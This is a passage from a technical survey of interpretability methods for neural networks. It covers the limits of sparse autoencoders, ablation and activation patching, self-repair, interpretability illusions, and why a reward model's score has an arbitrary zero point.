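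These limits apply to individual latents. In the temperature example, one latent can be active above 1.5 and another below 2.5, so that both are active only for mild. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, proved when such combinations work for ReLU SAEs. The concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it, must not touch any point outside the concept. If one concept forms a ring around another, no number of ReLU latents can isolate the ring.

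Combining latents helped a lot in their experiments. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven. They also trained SAEs on embeddings of images from ten classes and of reviews rated one to five stars. For 13 of these 15 concepts, several ReLU latents together scored better than any single one. But for 12 of the 15, a single TopK latent had the best score overall, so TopK's weak results on the artificial clusters don't carry over to all real data.

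### An encoder that measures distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both restrictions. It stores a prototype W_i for each latent, which is a point in the space of activations, and measures the squared distance from the input to each prototype:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − W_i‖²)

Sparsemax projects the scores onto the set of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Prototypes near the input get positive weights, and distant ones get exactly zero. With λ = 1 and prototypes at 1, 2 and 3, the input 2 gives the code (0, 1, 0), and 2.5 gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). The latent for mild is inactive at inputs 1 and 3. The number of active latents can vary between inputs.

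In the two-dimensional test, SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters, though it split one cluster in two. On activations from a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from a small artificial grammar, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On DINOv2 activations, with images from ten classes and 200 latents, SpaDE's latents again matched the classes best, with perfect scores for a few classes, including French horns and petrol pumps.

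The test on artificial clusters favours SpaDE, because its designers built it for the properties they had put into the data. The DINOv2 result is better evidence, but it comes from ten mutually exclusive classes, and most concepts in a text overlap. Hindupur and colleagues did not test a large language model. They also point out that SpaDE itself assumes concepts are far apart in Euclidean distance, and they don't claim it is the best SAE for every purpose.

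### Every token as a fresh draw

A photograph's patches can come from anywhere in the scene, but the tokens of a text come in order. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, showed what the SAE objective implies about that order. Over a text of T tokens, the loss is

Σ_t [‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λR(z_t)]

In Bayesian inference, the most probable codes are those that maximise P(activations | codes) × P(codes). Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. The reconstruction error then corresponds to the first factor, and the sparsity cost corresponds to the second, called the prior:

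P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λR(z_t))

A sparse autoencoder's prior is a product of identical factors, one for each token, so it treats the codes at different positions as independent and identically distributed. Shuffling all the tokens in the training data would leave the loss the same. Olshausen and Field had noted that their sparsity cost amounts to a prior in which the coefficients of a single image are independent. Lubana and colleagues extended this interpretation from coefficients to token positions.

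A prior of this kind allows codes to depend on each other, and neighbouring tokens with similar activations will often have similar codes. But the objective doesn't use this connection, and TopK turns part of the prior into a strict rule by giving the first token of a text exactly as many active latents as the thousandth.

Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with the activations of two language models. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at each position, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the activations there. It rose steadily along the text but stayed almost constant in a comparison series whose statistics did not change over time. They also tried to write each activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones, and 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of its variance. Some of this would happen by chance, because 500 random directions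 in a space of 4,096 dimensions explain about 12% of any vector on average, but the rest is hard to reconcile with the assumption that tokens are independent.

### How a fixed budget breaks up a smooth structure

Limiting the number of active latents can make an SAE encode similar activations with different latents. Suppose the activations lie in a plane, an SAE has 36 latents that point in directions 10 degrees apart, and only one may be active at a time. An activation at 4 degrees uses the latent at 0 degrees, and an activation at 6 degrees uses the latent at 10 degrees, so the two share no latent although they are only 2 degrees apart. Activations at 6 and 14 degrees do share a latent, despite being four times as far apart. The squared reconstruction error is still less than 1% of the activation's squared length.

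Lubana and colleagues proved a general version. It applies when the activations near some point vary in m independent ways and the SAE may use only K latents for each activation, with K smaller than m. To reconstruct those activations well, the SAE must use more than one set of active latents. This is because the decoder's output can vary in at most K independent ways while the same K latents are active, so it can't match activations that vary in m ways.

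If the intrinsic dimension rises along a text while K stays the same, this should happen more often later in the text. Someone comparing the codes of two late tokens could then conclude that the model treats them as unrelated even though their activations are almost the same.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into two parts:

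x_t ≈ Dz_predictable + Dz_novel

An attention layer computes the predictable code from the earlier tokens, with no limit on the number of active latents. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes a sparse code for the remaining, novel part. TopK fixes the number of active latents for each token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average. The independence assumption now applies only to the novel part, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be wrong there too.

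On Gemma-2-2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as the best ordinary SAE. Its normalised error was 0.139 on simple stories and 0.152 on code, compared with 0.152 and 0.149 for BatchTopK. The predictable part made up at least about three-quarters of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained around 65%. Most of the variation between activations therefore still passes through an ordinary sparse encoder.

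The predictable codes followed the structure of whole passages. In 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, they were much more similar within an event than across events, while the codes from ordinary SAEs showed little similarity between tokens even within an event. In chats, the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. For sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, clustering the predictable codes gave the correct grammatical structure, while clustering the SAE codes gave the misleading one.

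Part of this success is built in, because an attention layer averages over earlier tokens. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of these, so their predictable codes will change slowly whatever the model is doing. An experiment that changed the model's activations is more informative. The researchers gave Gemma a random walk through a small network of words, such as "apple" and "car", until its predictions followed the connections. They then replaced the last token's representation with that of another word in the network. With predictable codes, the model's next prediction changed as expected for four of the nine words. No other code produced the expected change for any word.

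Temporal Feature Analysis worked less well in deep layers. At about 81% of the depth of a Llama model, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context they no longer need to predict the next token. If so, the independence assumption may be about right in those layers.

### Days of the week in a circle

An SAE latent has a single direction, but some concepts may need more than one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) set out a test for such concepts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature with several dimensions is irreducible if no rotation or shift divides it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude don't form an irreducible feature if they vary independently, because they are then two separate features. A feature whose values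 lie on a circle is irreducible, since each coordinate limits the values the other can take.

The researchers used SAEs to search for such features. An SAE tends to represent a circle with many latents that point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped latents by the angle between their directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the plots for three of the groups showed the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle.

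A circle suits calendar arithmetic because adding days means turning by an angle, and Sunday leads back to Monday. To test whether models use it, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, compared with 31 for Mistral and 29 for Llama, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

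### Seven states or a continuous ring?

If the circle were a continuous feature, the points between Monday and Tuesday would also mean something. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea in more detail, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

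They fitted a smooth ring through the average representations of the seven days and moved a representation around it at constant speed. In layer 2, this changed the model's output in steps: it hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. An earlier study had found smooth changes and taken them as a sign of continuity, but it had intervened in a late layer.

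Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that could lie between the days on the ring. Clock times moved a day's representation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's representation halfway to its neighbour's changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the representation stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the ring instead of into the gap.

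These results suit SAEs better than a continuous ring would. Seven latents, one for each day, could represent seven separate states, and a weaker activation could represent uncertainty. The latents would leave out only the order of the days. How much that matters depends on whether models use the circle to calculate, and Gupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using it to calculate. Their findings concern a concept with only seven values, and they leave colour and other continuous concepts for later work. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a genuine state.

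### How SAEs divide a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study continuous concepts in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They use "manifold" to mean a curved structure with few dimensions, such as a circle or a bent sheet, and distinguish three ways an SAE can represent one. In capture, a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold, and their values give the position on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, with little overlap. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

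In a test with 48 artificial manifolds, including spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the manifolds when about four latents were active at a time. Using fewer shattered the manifolds, and using more diluted them. Someone using an SAE on a language model doesn't know the right number in advance, and it probably differs between concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the manifolds for concepts such as colour, temperature and years compactly. They showed dilution, needing far more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions. Most of the SAEs had some latents that activated for years with the same last digit and others that tracked the decade. Someone who looked at only one last-digit latent might label it "years ending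 in 7" and miss the timeline.

To find latents that belong together, the researchers recorded which ones were active at the same time. They fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, in which s_i is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The term h_i accounts for how often latent i is active. After accounting for the other latents, J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A large value of either sign suggests that the two latents share a manifold, because latents that cover different parts of a curve are rarely active together. In a small comparison with three latents from each of three known manifolds, this method separated the groups well, but the angle between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not.

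Bhalla and colleagues think dilution explains several disappointing results with SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same curve in different places, which would make their latents look unstable. Increasing one latent can push an activation off the curve, which would make steering unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test whether they account for the earlier results.

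### Latents as hypotheses

Defenders of SAEs often accept all these mismatches. They treat a latent as a suggestion about what to test next, which can be useful even if the latent doesn't match the shape of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues cite the use of SAEs to debug deployed models and to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

For example, Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with an SAE and confirmed it by changing activations. The SAE also had an advantage over a direct search. The researchers took one plane from SAE latents in layer 8 of Mistral and fitted another directly to that layer's activations, using the correct days as labels. In layer 8, the fitted plane was slightly better at changing the model's answer. When they used the same planes two layers earlier, the SAE's plane still made the model strongly prefer the new answer, by 2.32 logits on average,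 while the fitted plane left the old and new answers about level. With their grouping method, Bhalla and colleagues also found a structure that nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They have not yet shown that the model uses it.

The names people give to latents are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, using tokens sorted by first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter. The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests a concept more like "b near the start of the token or of a word inside it". A written rule for this latent had an accuracy of 0.93 on held-out tokens but an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so the usual check on a description can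 miss a large error. Researchers have even obtained interpretable-looking latents from networks with random weights.

Combining latents also gives mixed results. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens that activated two latents at once and found a well-fitting rule for 31% of the pairs. One latent for forms of "add" and another for verbs about sorting were both active on "add", "insert" and "delete", a group that neither latent showed alone. Other pairs were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance but had no recognisable meaning.

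The defence also applies only when the SAE finds a relevant latent. If a latent suggests that a model represents deception, an experiment can test this. If no latent does, the model may lack the concept, or it may represent it as a ring that ReLU latents can't isolate, a structure with more dimensions than k, or a curve spread over dozens of latents with unremarkable names. Failing to find a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, and a sensible next step would be to train a second SAE with a different encoder.

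## Removing parts of the network itself

The simplest experiment on a latent, or any other part of a network, is to remove it. Researchers call this ablation. Occlusion does the same to part of an input. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from the abilities that an animal or patient loses when that region is damaged. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note this parallel in *The Hydra Effect* and cite a proposal to treat ablation as the gold standard of evidence in interpretability.

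However, a network can't run with a part missing, because the next layer needs a vector of the usual size. Researchers have to choose numbers to replace the missing part's output, just as they have to choose a baseline for a missing word.

### What to put in the gap

Let A(x) be the value of a component, such as an attention head, on the input x. The table lists four replacements for A(x) and applies them to two small examples. In example 1, A is 9 or 11 equally often and the model outputs A. In example 2, A is −1 or 1 equally often and the model outputs A². The last two columns give the average squared change in the output.

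| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 101 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | The average of A over many inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Resample ablation | The value of A on another, randomly chosen input | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the output least | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the component in example 1 look extremely important, mainly because 0 is so far from 9 and 11. In example 2, the output is 1 for both of the component's values. Mean ablation still changes the output by 1, because it sets the component to its average of 0, a value the component never takes.

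An inactive ReLU unit normally outputs zero, so later layers received that value many times in training. A residual-stream vector has no such default value. If it is set to zero, normalisation can't rescale it to its usual length, so the next block receives an input unlike any it had in training. Zeroing the output of a single head is less extreme because that output is only one of many updates to the stream, but later layers may rely on the part of it that is the same on every input.

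Researchers still use different values to replace the parts they remove. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a model's components, but uses it in the main experiments, then repeats them with mean values. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes resampling, mean values and optimal constants as ways to replace everything outside a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to perform a task.

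### A constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, for example when a head's output from a prompt about Alice ends up in a prompt about Mary. Only deletion measures what the component contributed. Their method, optimal ablation, therefore looks for the constant

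a* = argmin_a E[loss(model's output with A = a, model's normal output)]

In practice, a* is estimated by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling also use replacements that carry no information about the particular input. If one of them does more damage than a*, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson measured this excess in GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of that from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation, so most of the loss the older methods measured on this task came from spoofing.

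The constant can still carry information about the task, even though it carries none about the individual prompt. Suppose a head signals that a name has occurred twice, and every prompt in the test repeats a name. A constant can then supply the signal, so the head scores zero even if the model would fail without that signal. A low score from optimal ablation means the model didn't need the component to tell these prompts apart.

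The same idea improves on the logit lens, which in effect sets all later updates to zero. Li and Janson left the later feed-forward blocks running and replaced only the outputs of the later attention layers with trained constants. In GPT-2 XL, the resulting predictions came within a loss of 0.01 of the model's own by about layer 35, while the tuned lens did not come that close at any layer.

### The second prompt decides what counts

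Activation patching takes the replacement from a chosen second prompt. The usual version has three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the last run it processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component set to its stored clean value. The score is the share of the clean behaviour that returns:

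score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the component scores 0.5.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". If the original and corrupted prompts ask where two different landmarks are, a component that recognises a question about a location has much the same value in both. Patching it therefore has little effect, even though the answer depends on it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives this as a reason why mean ablation found much more complete circuits than activation patching did.

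*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One swaps the key word for a similar one, as with the two landmarks. The other adds Gaussian noise to the key word's embedding, whose standard deviation is three times that of ordinary embeddings.

They first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier research had taken as a sign that the middle layers store facts. With swapped words, the peak was barely visible. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

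The other main test used GPT-2 Small and 500 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Zhang and Nanda either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added noise to it, then restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had identified the heads involved, so there was a list to compare with. These are the results when the probability of the right name measures the effect:

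| What the heads do | Found with swapped names | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer to the end of the prompt | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Detect the repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Steer attention away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Lower the score of the answer | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Continue patterns from earlier in the text | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but not the same six. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the three copying heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names only reversed their roles, whereas noise split the attention between them, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer attention brought the score back to 1.04 with swapped names, a full recovery, but only to 0.49 with noise.

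Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever a suitable pair exists, though they don't claim that results with noise are false. The two methods also measure somewhat different things, since noise removes far more information about a landmark than what distinguishes it from the Colosseum. The choice of which names to corrupt mattered too. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every variant found all three copying heads. Probability is a poor measure for heads that lower the answer's score, because it can't fall below zero. With swapped names, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that, whereas a difference between logits has no lower limit.

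For prompts with no natural counterpart, Li and Janson replace the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a window of five attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 42.6% of the answer's probability, compared with 20.2% after noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% after noise, so the important layers stood out more clearly.

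### When the rest of the network doesn't stay put

Even with a perfect replacement value, treating the change in the output as the component's contribution assumes that the rest of the network works as before and that no other part does the same job.

Suppose two components a and b both equal 1, and the model outputs the larger of them. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives each a score of zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. Patching gives each full credit, because in a corrupted run where both are 0, restoring either one brings the output back to 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally that in some models, any single patch flips a decision but no single ablation does. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends using patching and ablation together.

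Removing part of a real network can also change what the remaining parts do. McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers, one at a time, from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual statements. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score (logit) of the leading answer, lowered it less. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and had earlier been proposed as the reason models learn to compensate.

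*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same behaviour for individual heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. Rushing and Nanda compared a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with the change in that logit after the head was ablated. If a head adds 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up for 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

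Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which has no way of detecting a missing head. Removing a head usually shortens the residual-stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and no later component reacts,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

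If a logit is 15, a head adds 0.5 to it, and the divisor before the head is removed is 1.02 times the divisor after, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard this figure as only a rough indication. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank for 90.66% of tokens with resampling, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed, as RelP does.

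They don't think self-repair ruins the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head usually still looks important after self-repair lowers its score. Self-repair is a bigger problem for borderline heads and for claims about the size of an effect. Adding up individual effects is also an unreliable way to estimate the effect of restoring several components together. In Zhang and Nanda's factual-recall test with noise, restoring three, five or ten layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.

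### Activations outside the normal range

Patching only part of a vector can create a combination of values that no input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in which the normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that, among shapes without dents or holes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem. In such a box, every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. This is the independence condition again, applied to activations instead of table columns.

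They found such departures in three common procedures: adding the average activation difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a rotation of the activation vector that is meant to place one variable in a few coordinates, then swaps those coordinates between runs. In all three procedures, the altered activations were further from natural activations than natural activations were from each other.

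An unusual value is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. If they read only h₁, an unusual value of h₂ doesn't change the output, and if they use only the sign of h₁, changing it from 0.5 to 5 doesn't either. Whether the value is harmless also depends on the claim being made, because a value that leaves the final output unchanged can still mislead someone studying the layers in between.

Grant and colleagues also constructed a harmful case. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network chooses A if any of three ReLU units is active. One of these units computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four states. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network chooses A,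 but only because that unit rises from zero to 0.5. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a mechanism that no natural input uses. In an extended version of the network, the same patch looks safe in some contexts but produces a third answer, C, in others.

Their remedy adds a penalty when DAS learns its rotation:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × [½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)]

Here ĥ is the patched activation and h_CL is the average of natural activations that have the values the patch was meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small ε brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. On artificial data, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the rotation worked better on classes it had not been trained on.

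The penalty reduces all departures, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues warn that it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden routes. In their own example, the average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three units, so the network doesn't classify it as A. An average of natural states can therefore be unnatural, which is a problem for this remedy as well as for mean ablation.

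### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a related problem with methods like DAS that patch a single direction. Its smallest example maps an input x to three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so the input reaches the output only through the third.

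Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) replaces the sum h₁ + h₂ but leaves h₁ − h₂ and h₃ unchanged. With x = 1, the state is (1, 0, 1). Patching from a run with x = 5 raises the sum to 5 and keeps the difference at 1, so the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as the x = 5 run, even though the patch doesn't change h₃, the unit that normally carries the signal. The patch works because h₁ differs between the two runs and h₂ affects the output.

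In each feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, a matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which of two names comes first. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no preference remains.

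| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of the direction is the part that the three copying heads don't read, and removing it leaves the effect largely intact. In the feed-forward block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. This may explain why, in earlier work, small edits to a layer's weights could change a fact even when the layer didn't seem to store it.

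In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object to the word "illusion" and argue that these directions are simply facts about how networks represent information. They test the third unit of the small network, the one supposed to be correct, by removing the disconnected part. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct answer.

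That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length one before patching along it, which gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) has a remainder that points the same way, so it also passes the test. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test but not their calculation.

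Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A reduction of about 50% can mean as little as a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so three with this effect would change the answer. For the factual test, Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so they would not expect it to work on others.

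Both groups conclude that the feed-forward block contributes almost nothing to tracking the order of the names, so their dispute is narrower than it looks. The strongest evidence that patching can identify a direction the model doesn't use is independent of the disputed test. Patching one direction in the block had an effect, but patching the whole block did not. Makelov and colleagues also found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so finding an effective direction in a trained block doesn't by itself show that the block uses it.

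## Explaining a score that only means something in comparison

Makelov and colleagues measured the effect of their patches by the difference between the logits of two names, which is zero when GPT-2 gives both names the same probability. A reward model's score for a single response has no such neutral zero point, because the model learns from comparisons between responses. To explain the score, a researcher therefore first has to choose what to compare it with.

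### Why the zero is arbitrary

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) gives

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

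The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which is the log odds of the preference. If we add to every reward a number c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, every term in the first formula gains the same factor exp(c(x)), which cancels. Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the judges' choices, so it can't distinguish r from r + c.

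In theory, at least, the constant doesn't affect the language model that developers train with the reward either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from the usual training goal of high reward without straying far from a reference model. The best possible model for this goal gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the penalty for straying. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies all these products by exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

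Developers therefore choose the reward's zero point by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of fine-tuning GPT-3, describes shifting the reward so that responses written by human labellers scored 0 on average.

The table gives numbers for the earlier example of two reward models that are identical except that one adds ten points when the prompt contains "please". The prompt in the table contains that word.

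| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 13 |
| Response B | 1 | 11 |
| Empty response | −4 | 6 |
| Empty prompt and empty response | 0 | 0 |
| A minus B | 2 | 2 |
| A minus the empty response | 7 | 7 |
| A minus the empty prompt and response | 3 | 13 |

Both models give A an 88% probability of being preferred to B. An attribution method that uses an entirely empty input as its baseline has 3 points to divide in one model and 13 in the other, but the extra ten points are unrelated to any preference.

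Keeping the prompt and emptying only the response removes the bonus, but the empty response's score is also arbitrary. If no judge ever saw an empty response, a third model could score it at −1 instead of −4 and fit the training data just as well. The method would then have 4 points to divide instead of 7. Comparing A with B avoids both problems, because judges compare responses like these.

The subtraction also works for individual words. With Shapley values or integrated gradients, a word's score for the sum of two functions is the sum of its scores for each. If the prompt's words have the same baseline in both cases, these methods give "please" the same ten extra points for A and for B, which cancel in the difference. A prompt word keeps a score only if it affects the choice between A and B, as "briefly" might when A is shorter.

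The reward of a fixed reference response can also serve as the zero. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, so that a score of zero means an even chance of being preferred to the reference. For harmlessness, the paper uses variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, it subtracts an estimate of the reward that 85% of the language model's own responses fall below.

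They also warn that non-linear functions of the raw reward depend on c(x). Suppose someone converts A's score to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−r)) and explains that number. The sigmoid's slope is about 0.045 at a score of 3 and 0.000002 at a score of 13, so every gradient would be about 20,000 times smaller in the second model.

All of this assumes that a single score can describe the judges' preferences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test. If a single score works, judges who prefer A to B with log odds of 1, and B to C with log odds of 1, must prefer A to C with log odds of 2. In general, the log odds around any closed loop of comparisons must add up to zero. When they don't, the Bradley-Terry fit still returns scores, but these can reverse the ranking that judges would reach with full attention. Passing the test doesn't prove that the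 score measures quality, because judges who consistently favour short answers would pass too.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent collects rewards over many steps, and a wider range of reward functions leads to the same behaviour. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) encountered this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* when they applied saliency maps to learned rewards. They trained a network to reproduce the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal in one of two corners and 0 otherwise. The network received one image from before each move and one from after it.

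The correct rule needs both images, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the gradients were large almost only for the second image, so the three researchers guessed that the network was outputting 0 if it detected a goal in that image and 1 if it didn't. They tested this with handmade images. The output was close to 1 when they removed the goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when they added a second goal and the agent reached one of the two.

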